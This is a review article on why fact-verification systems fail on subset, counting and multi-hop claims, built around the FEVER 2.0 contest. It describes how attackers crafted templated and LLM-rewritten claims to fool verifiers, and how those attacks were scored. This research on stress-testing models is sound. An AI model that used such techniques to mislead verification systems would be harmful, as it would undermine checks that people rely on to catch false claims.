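# Why fact-verification models fail on subset, counting and multi-hop temporal claims

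## What a fact-verification system does and how attacks on it are scored

An automated fact-verification (or fact-checking) system takes a written statement (the claim), finds text that bears on it (the evidence) and returns a verdict. Much of the research relies on FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification), a dataset of 185,445 claims introduced by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018). Annotators wrote the claims from the opening sections of Wikipedia pages, often altering a fact. In a separate round, they checked each claim against Wikipedia without seeing the sentence it came from.

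By the summer of 2018 the best system handled nearly two claims in three. Systems of that generation did much worse on claims that are just as grammatical and checkable but require comparing sizes through a containing region, making a complete count, or connecting facts and dates from several pages. In 2019 the FEVER organisers invited people to write claims that would break the systems. The contest's scoring rules depend on whether each attack claim is fair.

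### From claim to verdict

*DeSePtion* (Hidey, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the task with the claim "Murda Beatz's real name is Marshall Mathers." Murda Beatz is a Canadian hip hop producer, and Marshall Mathers is the real name of the rapper Eminem. A typical FEVER system checks the claim in three steps.

It begins with document search, which narrows Wikipedia to a handful of pages. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports that most teams in the first FEVER contest pulled names, noun phrases and capitalised expressions out of the claim, then matched them against page titles or sent them to a search engine. This is easy in this example because "Murda Beatz" is the title of a page. "Marshall Mathers" may also bring in Eminem's page, which is unnecessary but does little harm.

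The next step is sentence selection. The system scores the sentences on those pages for how well they fit the claim, by counting shared words, measuring similarity or running a trained classifier, and keeps the best few. The sentence needed for this claim gives the producer's name as Shane Lee Lindstrom and his professional name as "Murda Beatz".

A second classifier then compares the claim with the kept sentences and picks the verdict. This step, called natural language inference, decides whether one text supports another, contradicts it or leaves it open. The right answer is "refuted". Reaching it takes a little more than word matching, because "Marshall Mathers" appears nowhere in the evidence, but one sentence of evidence is enough to decide, and the claim contains the words needed to find it.

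When several sentences mattered, the 2018 teams had to combine them. The winners, from the University of North Carolina (UNC), joined the sentences into one text for the classifier. A Columbia University team ran its classifier on each sentence separately and took a majority vote. Either method works for Murda Beatz, but if a claim's truth depends on two sentences jointly, the voting method never considers them together. This problem could affect only a minority of FEVER claims, since 16.82% need more than one sentence and 12.15% need sentences from more than one page.

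Newer systems keep the same basic structure. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) describes a four-stage pipeline in which the first stage picks out claims worth checking and the last writes a justification.

### Why a correct label can earn nothing

FEVER annotators labeled a claim "supported" if the selected sentences alone gave strong reason to believe it, "refuted" if they gave strong reason to disbelieve it, and "not enough information" if nothing in Wikipedia could settle it. They were instructed not to use their own knowledge. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer does not refute the claim that she is Canadian, because a person can hold two citizenships.

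Label accuracy is the share of claims with the right label. The main measure, the FEVER score, is stricter:

FEVER score = (claims with the right label and, unless that label is "not enough information", at least one complete set of annotated evidence) ÷ (all claims)

*Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2019) gives the example claim "Lily James has been on TV." One sentence about her start in a British television series is enough evidence. So is a sentence on her page about her role in *Downton Abbey*, combined with a sentence on another page identifying *Downton Abbey* as a television series. A system that answers "supported" but returns only one sentence of that pair gets no credit.

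The scoring is this strict because a system can get many labels right without finding the evidence. On a test set with equal numbers of each label, guessing gets a third of them right. In the 2018 contest, the organisers' simple baseline system reached 48.84% label accuracy but a FEVER score of only 27.45%, so a good part of its correct labels came without the evidence to justify them. For UNC's winning system the two figures were much closer, at 68.21% and 64.21%.

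The measure has two weaknesses. Because "not enough information" needs no evidence, a system that always gives that answer scores 33.33% on a balanced test. The annotated evidence is also incomplete. Thorne and colleagues had expert annotators search without a time limit and found that the ordinary annotators had recorded 72.36% of the evidence. A system can therefore score zero for returning valid evidence that nobody recorded. After the 2018 contest, volunteers checked evidence that systems had returned for 618 claims and found 308 valid sets missing from the records.

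### The build, break and fix contest

Liu and colleagues sort attacks on fact-checkers by whether the attacker changes the claim, the evidence, or matched pairs of the two. Subset, counting and multi-hop temporal attacks all rely on the wording of the claim. The attacker cannot alter Wikipedia. Planting false evidence is studied separately and is not covered here.

The second contest, FEVER 2.0, set those terms. *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2019) describes its three phases. In the build phase, teams submitted systems trained on FEVER. Three new systems qualified (DOMLIN, GPLSI and Columbia's CUNLP), and the organisers added the four best systems of 2018 and their own baseline, for a total of eight targets.

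In the break phase, attackers submitted up to 1,000 new claims each, split equally among the three labels. To prepare, they could send samples of 50 claims to a web portal twice a day and get back the FEVER score of every hosted system. The portal did not show how the systems worked, but Thorne and Vlachos had already released packaged copies of the 2018 systems that anyone could run. The organisers' annotators then judged the submitted claims.

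Four outside teams took part. TMLab used a modified version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write claims from pairs of linked Wikipedia pages, and had people label the results. Columbia's team wrote some claims by hand and generated others by rule. Youngwoo Kim and James Allan of the University of Massachusetts Amherst entered as NbAuzDrLqg. *FEVER Breaker's Run of Team NbAuzDrLqg* (Kim and Allan, 2019) describes 203 claims, about half of them from a template called SubsetNum, which compares the sizes of two places using a larger region that contains the first. Papelo, whose 2018 system was among the targets, sent only "not enough information" claims and so did not qualify. The organisers entered a fifth attack, a set of rules that reworded or negated existing claims.

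The fix phase gave builders half of the attack claims to learn from and held back the rest for testing. Only Columbia submitted a repaired system.

### Potency, correct rate and resilience

The contest needed one number for an attack and another for a system. In November 2019 Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, set out both. Write F(s, a) for the FEVER score of system s on the claims of attack a, and S for the set of systems under attack. Then:

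raw potency(a) = average over all s in S of [1 − F(s, a)]

The correct rate c(a) is the share of the attack's claims that annotators found grammatical, correctly labelled and within the task's guidelines. Multiplying the two gives the figure that ranks attackers:

adjusted potency(a) = c(a) × raw potency(a)

Kim and Allan's claims had a raw potency of 79.66%, which means the eight systems averaged a FEVER score of only about 20% on them. The claims' correct rate was 64.71%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 51.5%, which the FEVER 2.0 results list simply as "potency", so the same attack can appear with two very different potencies. Kim and Allan's own tally of rejected claims is 39.6%, more than the 35.3% implied by the official correct rate, and they do not explain the difference.

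Raw potency can be high even when the claims have not been altered to fool a system. When Thorne and colleagues ran unaltered FEVER claims through six systems as if they were an attack, the raw potency was 44.79%, because the systems got many of those claims wrong.

Resilience is the counterpart for systems, an average of FEVER scores in which fairer attacks weigh more:

resilience(s) = Σ c(a) × F(s, a) ÷ Σ c(a), summed over all attacks a

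| System | Entered | FEVER score, ordinary claims (%) | Resilience (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papelo | 2018 | 57.36 | 37.31 |
| UCLMR | 2018 | 62.52 | 35.83 |
| DOMLIN | 2019 | 68.46 | 35.82 |
| CUNLP (Columbia) | 2019 | 67.08 | 32.92 |
| UNC | 2018 | 64.21 | 30.47 |
| Athene | 2018 | 61.58 | 25.35 |
| GPLSI | 2019 | 58.07 | 19.63 |
| Baseline | 2018 | 27.45 | 11.06 |

Every system scored much lower under attack, and the ranking changed. Papelo came first, although six of the others beat it on ordinary claims. This may be partly because it mostly fell back on "not enough information", the one answer that needs no evidence, a habit Thorne and colleagues noticed when they attacked it with their rules. A system that always gave that answer would score 33.33% on a balanced set, which is higher than five of the eight systems scored. The comparison is rough because the annotators' rejections left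 the set unbalanced, but it suggests that a system can reach a resilience in the thirties with little real checking.

The two score columns are also easy to mix up. The resilience of Columbia's repaired system rose by 3.69 points. Kim and Allan describe the system as rising from 32.92% to 68.80%, but that compares its old resilience with its new FEVER score on ordinary claims.

### Why the label has to be right

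If the attacker mislabels a claim, a system that answers correctly is scored as wrong. Kim and Allan had this problem with an attack built on Wikipedia sentences of the form "it is not clear whether". One of their claims was that in 1899 Arnold Droz-Farny proved the theorem named after him. According to Wikipedia, he stated the theorem that year, but it is not clear whether he had a proof, so they labelled the claim "not enough information". The annotators disagreed, and rejected 17 of the 20 claims of this type that they judged.

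Thorne and colleagues tested an automatic attack that replaced words with synonyms and machine-translated claims into another language and back. It had the highest raw potency of any attack they tried, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were sound. Some of the unsound claims used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and others replaced a name with a pronoun. Adjusting for soundness reduced the attack's potency to 22.32%, about half that of the unaltered claims.

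Language models write fluent claims, but fluency is a poor guide to soundness. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B rewrite 400 refuted FEVER claims in five styles each. They then gave the rewrites and the evidence to two verifiers trained on FEVER. The usual success rate counts every rewrite that the verifier no longer labels "refuted". Cen and colleagues also checked whether each rewrite still made the original false claim. Their program breaks the original claim into subject, relation, object and qualifiers such as dates and quantities, and tests whether each piece still follows from the rewrite.

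Rewrites often did not keep the original falsehood. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, and the evidence gave 2007. Mistral-7B's rewrite changed the date to 2007 and added a rumour that shooting took place in 2005. The verifier changed its answer, so the usual measure counts the attack as a success, even though the rewrite had removed the false date. In the worst case, where Mistral-7B rewrote claims by leaving details out, 294 of 375 rewrites (78.40%) changed one verifier's answer, but only one (0.27%) did so while keeping the falsehood.

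The inflation varied widely. GPT-4.1 fooled the other verifier 57.10% of the time when it wrote in a style modelled on the attacks of Hidey and colleagues, with several propositions, temporal reasoning and ambiguous names, and 51.66% survived the check. So complex claims can often fool a verifier even when the rewrites are valid. The checking program agreed with human judges on 87.5% of a 400-pair sample, but the humans had rejected about a fifth of the rewrites it passed. Cen and colleagues did not test it on claims that need several linked pieces of evidence, so human annotators are still the safer check for attacks like those in FEVER 2.0.

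### Deduction, induction and composition

The FEVER 2.0 organisers singled out SubsetNum and Columbia's multi-hop claims, which need at least two linked facts, as exposing the systems' limits in "inductive reasoning and composition of knowledge".

Deduction is reasoning whose conclusion must be true if its premises are true. Kim and Allan's SubsetNum rule is an example: if region A is part of B, and B is smaller than C, then A is smaller than C.

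Induction draws a general conclusion from observed cases, and a further case could overturn it. For example, someone might open forty Wikipedia pages about towns, find a population figure on each, and conclude that every town's page has one, but the next page could lack one.

Composition means combining facts from separate places to reach a conclusion that none of them states alone. For example, FEVER includes the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One Wikipedia page places the riots in Los Angeles County and another lists that county as the most populous, so the claim follows only from both pages together.

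Composition concerns how many facts go into an inference, while deduction and induction concern how securely the conclusion follows, so an inference can be both composed and deductive. The Rodney King claim and SubsetNum are both. Classing SubsetNum as deductive fits poorly with the organisers' word "inductive", but they were describing the systems' failures, and a system may fail on a deductive claim for reasons that have little to do with deduction. The following sections examine how well the organisers' phrase fits each kind of claim.

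## Size comparisons that pass through a containing region

Kim and Allan submitted the claim "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh" to FEVER 2.0. Nerva is a town of about 5,000 people and Madhya Pradesh is one of the largest states in India, so the claim is false. It belongs to SubsetNum, the template attack that compares two places through a larger region containing the first. None of the eight systems in the contest's results gave the right label with the right evidence for any of the 38 SubsetNum claims that passed the annotators' checks.

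### The Nerva claim step by step

Kim and Allan supply three sentences as evidence, each from a different Wikipedia page. Nerva's page describes it as a town and municipality in the province of Huelva, in southern Spain. The province's page gives Huelva's area as 10,148 km², and Madhya Pradesh's page gives a total area of 308,252 km².

The verdict follows in three steps:

1. Nerva lies inside Huelva, so its area is at most 10,148 km².
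2. Huelva, at 10,148 km², is smaller than Madhya Pradesh, at 308,252 km², by a factor of about thirty.
3. Nerva is therefore smaller than Madhya Pradesh, and the claim that it is larger is refuted.

A checker can be certain of the verdict without knowing that Nerva covers about 55 km², because the town lies within Huelva and so can't be larger than it.

The difficulty is finding the sentence about Huelva. "Nerva" and "Madhya Pradesh" both appear in the claim and are titles of Wikipedia pages, so a system that searches for the names in the claim will find those two pages easily. The word "Huelva" is not in the claim. A system can get it only from Nerva's page, and would then have to run another search for the province. Even if that search finds the province's page, the sentence needed is "Its area is 10,148 km²", which shares almost nothing with the claim except the word "area" and doesn't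 name the province. A program that ranks sentences by their similarity to the claim is unlikely to pick it.

The claim names only one region that contains Nerva, Spain. But Spain covers about 506,000 km² and is larger than Madhya Pradesh, so knowing that Nerva is in Spain doesn't settle the comparison. The checker needs a containing region that is smaller than Madhya Pradesh.

### A hundred claims from one template

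Kim and Allan wrote all of their attacks by hand except SubsetNum. For that one, they extracted a list of regions from Wikipedia, worked out which regions lie inside others, and parsed the area of each. They then used a template to turn these facts into 100 claims, of which 50 were labeled "supported", 50 "refuted" and none "not enough information".

They had tried the idea on population before the contest, with the claim "Idonesia does have the larger population than the town of Abu Al-Khaseeb" (the spelling is theirs). Abu Al-Khaseeb is a town in southern Iraq. Iraq has 37 million people and Indonesia has over 261 million, so the town must have fewer people than Indonesia, and the claim is supported. The figure for Iraq is even harder to find than the area of Huelva. It appears in a sentence about religion that begins "Around 95% of the country's 37 million citizens are Muslims" and doesn't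 contain the word "population". Three of the seven systems they tried gave the right label, but none returned the right evidence.

The trial claim is clumsy as well as misspelt, and clumsy wording was the main reason why annotators rejected SubsetNum claims in the contest. Kim and Allan report verdicts on 47 of the claims. The annotators accepted 36 (77%) and judged seven ungrammatical, three wrongly labelled, and one both. They accepted only 13 of the 42 attack claims that Kim and Allan had written by hand. The difference makes sense because a program that compares two recorded areas has little chance of getting the label wrong, whereas the labels of the handwritten claims often depended on how a reader interpreted a phrase such as "it is not clear".

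So bad claims can't explain the low scores on SubsetNum. The organisers also excluded rejected claims from their breakdown by attack type. They counted 38 accepted SubsetNum claims, while Kim and Allan counted 36, and neither report explains the difference.

### When the rule holds

Write m(X) for the quantity in question, such as the area of region X. The rule works for any quantity where a part can never have more than the whole:

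if A is part of B, then m(A) ≤ m(B); and if m(B) < m(C), then m(A) < m(C)

If one region has a smaller area or population than another, so does every place inside it. The same holds for counts, such as the number of hospitals, but not for averages or densities. Nerva has about 92 inhabitants per km², while the Cuenca Minera, the district of Huelva that contains it, has about 24. A third region with 50 inhabitants per km² would be denser than the district but less dense than Nerva. Extending the SubsetNum template to density, average income or average temperature would therefore produce claims with wrong labels.

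The rule also gives no answer when B is larger than C. For example, Huelva is larger than Zalamea la Real (about 239 km²) and Minas de Riotinto (about 23 km²), two of Nerva's neighbours in Huelva. Nerva, at 55 km², is smaller than Zalamea la Real but larger than Minas de Riotinto. If the only evidence is that Nerva lies in Huelva and that Huelva is larger than some other place, the right verdict is "not enough information".

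These comparisons work only if "part of" means entirely inside. People often call Russia a European country, and Europe is smaller than Antarctica, but Russia is larger than Antarctica because most of its territory is in Asia. The figures also need to measure the same thing at about the same time. The figure for Iraq is 37 million citizens, while the figure for Indonesia is 261 million people. That difference doesn't matter when the gap is this wide, but it could in a close comparison.

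A weakness of the SubsetNum attack is that a system could label every claim correctly without looking up any figures. Each claim compares a place inside some region with another place that is larger than the whole region, so the system only has to assume that the contained place is the smaller of the two. Kim and Allan describe no claims where the region is larger than the other place and the inference fails. Such claims would be needed to tell whether a system was making this inference or just assuming that towns are small.

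### Why "inductive" is the wrong word

The SubsetNum rule is deductive. If the three sentences about Nerva are true, the town cannot be larger than Madhya Pradesh, regardless of what is on any other Wikipedia page. One could reach the same verdict inductively by noticing that every Spanish town one has come across is smaller than every Indian state and concluding that Nerva must be too.

Thorne and colleagues, the contest's organisers, also write that the attack requires "transitive reasoning" about the area and size of regions. This describes the attack better than "inductive", which they do not define. A relation is transitive if it holds between A and C whenever it holds between A and B and between B and C. For example, if Huelva is smaller than Madhya Pradesh and Madhya Pradesh is smaller than India, then Huelva is smaller than India. SubsetNum also requires the inference that a region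 inside another is no larger than it.

Liu and colleagues still used the word "inductive" in 2025, when they listed SubsetNum among attacks that exploit weaknesses in inductive reasoning.

SubsetNum does not involve counting either, despite the "Num" in its name. The system has to compare two figures that Wikipedia already states. The next section covers Kim and Allan's claims about how many people have done something or who was the last to do it.

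The choice of word affects which remedy a person would try. If the problem were inductive, training a system on many more examples might help it generalise better. But in the Nerva case, the system lacks one specific fact, the area of Huelva, and then has to compare two numbers. More examples of towns and states won't supply that fact, though they might teach the system to guess well without it.

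### What the eight systems scored

On the 38 accepted claims, the eight systems had an average label accuracy of 16.12%, plus or minus 17.08 points, or about 49 correct labels in 304 attempts. Their average FEVER score was 0.00% because they never returned the full annotated evidence along with a correct label.

The average label accuracy is lower than random guessing would give. Every SubsetNum claim is either supported or refuted, so guessing between those two labels would average 50%, and guessing among all three labels would average 33%. The spread is also larger than the average. If it is a standard deviation, as is usual, at least one system must have got around a third of the labels right while others did much worse.

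To do worse than chance, a system has to lean consistently towards a wrong answer. Kim and Allan had predicted what it would be: systems would fail to find the evidence and answer "not enough information". The organisers did not publish a breakdown of the wrong answers, but the accuracy allows an estimate. Let q be the share of claims on which systems answered "not enough information", and p the share of their other answers that were right. Then:

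label accuracy = (1 − q) × p

If the systems did no better than a coin toss when choosing between "supported" and "refuted", an accuracy of 16.12% means they answered "not enough information" on about 68% of the claims. If those choices were always right, the figure is about 84%. The true share must lie between the two unless the systems did worse than a coin toss. This agrees well with the prediction.

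### Did the systems fail to find the facts or to use them?

A system scores zero if it misses even one annotated sentence, so a score of zero doesn't establish that the systems couldn't reason about size. Liu and colleagues interpret the result as a complete failure to retrieve evidence, and this reading has good support.

The best analysis comes from Hidey and Diab (2018). In *Team SWEEPer*, they analysed their own entry in the first FEVER contest by how many sentences of evidence each claim needed. Their system was not one of the eight attacked in 2019, but Hidey was also on the Columbia team that entered one of those eight.

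| Evidence sentences needed | Right label (%) | All evidence sentences found (%) | All pages found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74 | 86 | 93 |
| 2 | 65 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 or more | 73 | 3 | 14 |

A SubsetNum claim needs three sentences from three pages. A system that found complete evidence 3% of the time would do so for about one of the 38 claims and would still have to label it correctly, so a score of zero is not surprising. The 3% is only a rough guide because very few claims needed three or more sentences. The drop between claims needing one sentence and those needing two is more reliable. Hidey and Diab attribute it largely to page retrieval, which did poorly when the evidence was on two different pages.

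The system correctly labelled 73% of the claims that needed three or more sentences of evidence, although it almost never had that evidence. This was possible on ordinary FEVER claims perhaps because the wording or part of the evidence often reveals the label. SubsetNum claims probably offer fewer such hints, since the same template produced equal numbers of supported and refuted claims.

The wrong labels may also come from missing evidence rather than faulty reasoning. Suppose a system finds the sentences about Nerva and Madhya Pradesh but not the one about Huelva. FEVER does not allow outside knowledge, so "not enough information" is the right verdict on those two sentences. They do not give Nerva's size, and Spain, which contains Nerva, is larger than Madhya Pradesh. Even a perfect verdict step would therefore give the wrong label for the claim.

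One other attack in the contest had a FEVER score of zero, and it didn't involve size. TMLab rewrote Wikipedia sentences using words borrowed from other texts. The systems labelled about 43% of these claims correctly but never found the annotated evidence. There were only nine claims, but they show that an attack can reduce the score to zero just by preventing systems from finding the evidence.

Missing annotations could also have played a part. Nerva is in Andalusia, a region of about 87,000 km², which is smaller than Madhya Pradesh too. A system could have soundly refuted the claim using Andalusia's area or the town's own 55 km². But it would have earned credit only if annotators had recorded that evidence, and Kim and Allan's paper lists only the Huelva sentences for this claim. For the Abu Al-Khaseeb claim, the population of the surrounding Basra Governorate would be as good evidence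 as that of Iraq.

Unrecorded evidence probably explains only a small part of the result. FEVER accepts evidence only from the sentences in a page's introduction, and the area of a small town usually appears in a data box beside the text. If the systems had regularly found good evidence that nobody had recorded, they would surely have found the recorded evidence at least once in 304 attempts, and they should also have got more of the labels right.

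The systems might have failed at the comparison even if they had found the facts. One of Kim and Allan's trial claims, "Borneo is larger than Crete Island", gives a reason for doubt. It names both islands, so no containing region is needed. The evidence is that Borneo is the third-largest island in the world and Crete the 88th-largest. Five of the seven systems still got the label wrong, and only the one from UNC returned both the right label and the right evidence. This is a single claim, and the word "largest" on both pages may have confused the systems, but the result suggests that comparing sizes was a problem in itself. Hidey and colleagues similarly considered the neural networks of the time unreliable on numerical statements, and they added hand-written rules for comparing dates to the repaired Columbia system, which a later section describes. Those rules don't cover areas or populations,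 and the published results by attack type include only Hidey and colleagues' own attacks, so it is unknown whether the repair helped with SubsetNum.

Giving a system all three sentences and asking only for the verdict would separate the two problems. Neither Kim and Allan nor the organisers did this. The 2019 results therefore show that the systems failed to find the evidence for these claims, but not how many of the systems could have used it.

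### No rerun on newer language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the SubsetNum claims on language models from 2024 to 2026. Liu and colleagues called the attack unsolved in September 2025, and none of the three defences they found against misleading claims addresses it. But their SubsetNum scores date from 2019, so "unsolved" means that no one has shown a fix, not that current models still fail.

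The closest tests change the claims in other ways. Mamta and Cocarascu (2025), in *FactEval*, applied 17 small changes to the words and characters of FEVER claims and found that these easily caused errors in the language models they tested. Changes such as typing errors and repeated words don't add a containing region to the argument. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) is closer in subject. It alters the numbers in real-world claims in six ways, for example by writing "350" in words, putting "about" in front of it, or replacing it with a range or a random value. The method starts by locating the numbers in the claim, so it could not be applied to the Nerva claim, whose figures are all in the evidence.

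A rerun would also need a different design to be informative. Current language models would probably label most SubsetNum claims correctly just from knowing, from their training text, that a Spanish town is smaller than an Indian state, so label accuracy alone would measure memory. Using invented places, with made-up areas supplied as evidence, would prevent this. The set would also need claims in which the containing region is larger than the place it is compared with, so that a model that always picks the contained place as the smaller one gets some of them wrong.

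## Claims about how many, all, none and last

Some claims depend on a whole set of people or events, unlike SubsetNum's size comparisons. Kim and Allan wrote claims that more than 10 people have walked on the Moon, that no university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents, that the Republic of Ireland has executed nobody since 1960, and that Barack Obama is the first president born in America. Often one example is enough to disprove such a claim, but proving it takes a complete list.

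### One example or a complete list

Linguists treat such claims as relations between two sets. Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, set out the standard definitions. Let R be the things the claim is about and S the things that have the property in question. Then:

- "all R are S" is true if R ⊆ S
- "no R is S" is true if R ∩ S = ∅
- "some R are S" is true if R ∩ S ≠ ∅
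- "exactly three R are S" is true if |R ∩ S| = 3
- "most R are S" is true if |R ∩ S| > ½|R|

The claim that all R are S is false if one member of R is outside S, but a checker must go through every member of R to be sure it is true. Claims with "only", "first" and "last" also require an exhaustive check. For example, "Obama was the first president born in America" is true only if he was born there and no earlier president was.

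| Claim | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 people did it | Any 11 people who did it | A complete list of 10 or fewer |
| No university has more than 5 | The number for every university, none above 5 | One university with 6 |
| All R are S | A complete list of R, each of them in S | One R outside S |
| Only A did it | A did it, and a complete list has nobody else | One other person who did it |
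| A was the first (or last) to do it | A did it, and a complete list has nobody earlier (or later) | One person who did it earlier (or later) |
| Exactly n people did it | A complete list of n | Any n + 1 people, or a complete list of fewer |

To verify that most members of R have some property, a checker needs to know both how many members have it and how large R is. Forty examples are enough to establish "most" if R has 60 members, but not if it has 600.

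The university claim is false because eight presidents are alumni of Harvard, according to its Wikipedia page, so a checker does not need to look at any other university. If the claim had set the limit at 20, a checker could have supported it only by counting the presidents among every university's alumni. The facts about one earlier president are likewise enough to check the claim about Obama. Bill Clinton was president from 1993 to 2001, before Obama took office in 2009, and was born in Arkansas, a US state. Nearly any other recent predecessor would do as well, although Kim and Allan thought a system would have to "collect and combine many evidences" for this claim.

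### Sentences that stand in for the list

A single sentence can sometimes replace a complete list as evidence, because its writer had the list. Wikipedia describes Michael Manning as the "twenty-ninth and last" person executed in the Republic of Ireland and dates his hanging to 20 April 1954. Kim and Allan built an attack called FiniteSet on sentences like this. It uses the rule that if someone was the ninth and last to do a thing, only nine people did it and nobody did it later. The claim that Ireland has executed nobody since 1960 then follows, because Manning's execution was the last and took place before 1960.

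That makes the claim true, but Kim and Allan's paper lists its label as "refuted". This may be a mistake in the paper. If the contest used the same label, a system that reasoned correctly would have scored zero on this claim.

A small change in a claim's wording can change whether the evidence supports it. According to his page, Harrison Schmitt was the twelfth person to set foot on the Moon, so at least twelve people have done it, and the claim "more than 10" is supported. The claim "exactly 12" is not, because there could have been a thirteenth. Another page lists twelve Apollo astronauts who walked on the Moon, but to support "exactly 12", a checker would still need to know that nobody outside the Apollo programme had. "Last" can also go out of date, since it means last at the time of writing.

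When no sentence gives the total, a checker has to decide how to treat missing information. *LLMpedia* (2026), a framework for writing out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge, tells its checking model never to count a claim as refuted just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without this rule, a careless judge mistakes omission for contradiction and marks too many claims false. With "no", "only" and "last", a checker can also make the opposite mistake and treat missing evidence as support. For example, a system that searches for Irish executions after 1960 and finds none may take that as support for a claim that there were none. But the search could have missed one, so the right verdict is "not enough information" unless some page covers all the executions.

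### Three accepted claims

The 2019 contest barely tested claims of this kind. Kim and Allan put the university claim in a group called EntityLess, whose claims contain few names to search for. The claim's useful words are "university", "alumni" and "U.S.", but it lacks "Harvard", the word that would lead to the evidence. Kim and Allan submitted ten EntityLess and ten FiniteSet claims. The annotators judged five of each and accepted two EntityLess claims and one FiniteSet claim. They found three of the other FiniteSet claims ungrammatical and one wrongly labelled.

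The Moon and Obama claims were not used in the contest. Kim and Allan tested them beforehand on seven systems, and for each claim three systems gave the right label. The organisers' baseline was one of the three both times. It labelled four of Kim and Allan's five trial claims correctly, although it had the lowest score of any system on ordinary claims, while Papelo's and Columbia's systems got none right. None of the five claims had the label "not enough information", which was Papelo's usual answer. Results like these probably reflect each system's default answer more than its ability to count.

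### When a few cases pass for all of them

Suppose a system checks the university claim by reading the pages of ten universities, finds at most five presidents on each, and answers "supported". This inference is inductive, and Harvard's page is a counterexample. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning enumerative induction, where confidence grows with the number of confirming cases, and contrasts it with induction that relies on the variety of those cases.

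The number of cases is a poor guide when exceptions are rare. If exactly one of N universities breaks the rule and the system reads k pages picked at random, the chance of missing the exception is

1 − k/N

If a claim about all 100 universities is false because of one exception, and the system reads pages for ten of them chosen at random, there is a 90% chance that every page it reads will agree with the claim. The organisers' phrase "inductive reasoning" would suit the mistake of generalising from those ten pages better than it suits SubsetNum.

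Language models have made this mistake in mathematics. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) tested 29 models on 200 olympiad-level inequality problems and used another model to flag solutions that drew a general conclusion from a few worked numbers, for example that an inequality always holds because it holds for 1, 2 and 3. On average, 59.7% of solutions had this fault, compared with 6.5% for OpenAI's o3, the best model overall. The gap suggests that the mistake was already becoming less common in the strongest models of the time.

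Other experiments, adapted from a test that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960, let the model choose which cases to look at. In Wason's test, people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other triples. Many guessed "even numbers rising by two" and tried 8, 10, 12, which fitted. The actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so triples that matched their guess could never reveal that it was too narrow.

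Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, ran this game with eleven model configurations, for up to 45 rounds and 80 games each. Most models mainly proposed triples that fitted their current guess. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with its reasoning mode on, tried about one triple that contradicted its guess for every seven that fitted it. Models that looked for contradictions more often were also more likely to find the rule. Two instructions borrowed from psychology, to try an opposite case and to keep track of the rule's complement, raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those averages match the results for the six configurations that reason before answering. In the five that answer directly, the instruction to track the complement lowered the average from about 19% to 13%.

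*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers with words. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis" and have to work out that the hidden category was animals, when vertebrates would also fit. Over 100 games, GPT-5.2-Chat did best of the twelve models, succeeding 75% of the time. It expected 27% of its tests to fit its guess. Models without a reasoning mode used such tests on 66% to 82% of their turns and succeeded at most 41% of the time.

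These games are only an indirect guide to fact-checking, for a reason that Bertolazzi and colleagues explain. In the games, the guess is too narrow, so only cases outside it can expose the error. A false "all" or "no" claim is too broad, so checking more cases inside it will eventually turn up the exception, as a checker would find by going through the universities one by one. The danger in fact-checking is stopping too soon, or reading only the pages that a search ranks first. None of these experiments gives a model a factual claim along with a handful of confirming pages, which is the situation a fact-checker faces.

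Training a model to look for exceptions can also cause errors. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) took 6,748 undergraduate theorems, removed one condition at a time from each, and used a program to check whether a model could find a case that disproves the weakened statement. After training on counterexamples alone, one model's success rate on true theorems fell from 27% to zero, because it had learned what a counterexample looks like but not that it must disprove the statement. A fact-checker with the same fault would refute true universal claims.

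### Missing members, misjudged members and wrong totals

A model checking the claim that exactly 12 people have walked on the Moon can reach the wrong verdict even when it tries to list them all. It can leave out Harrison Schmitt, include an astronaut who flew to the Moon but never landed, or identify all twelve correctly and then count eleven. Better search helps only with the first error, and a calculator only with the third.

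Recent studies of counting in language models test parts of this task. Those discussed below give the model the full text and ask for a number or some other answer about it, but do not ask it to verify a claim.

Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, come closest to separating the three mistakes. They gave sixteen models between 2 and 2,000 items at a time and asked, for instance, how many of a set of film reviews were positive. They used only items that every model had judged correctly on its own, so wrong answers could not be due to items that were too hard. Most models did well on small sets and got gradually worse as the sets grew. At 1,000 items or more, no model was right more than 40% of the time. GPT-5 had the best average over all sizes, 81.8%.

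To find where the errors came from, a cheaper group of models was asked to write out a judgement for each item before giving the total. Some runs judged every item correctly but gave the wrong total, and others misjudged items. Above 100 items, roughly 25% to 45% of failures involved both errors. The models left out items in 171 of 4,620 runs, nearly always when there were 500 or more, and suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those 171. When items are missing, a user would usually get a confident total based on an incomplete list.

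The length of the text mattered less than the number of items. When Chen and colleagues added irrelevant sentences that more than doubled the length of each item, the success rate hardly changed. So a claim about 300 short entries may be harder to check than one about 30 long ones.

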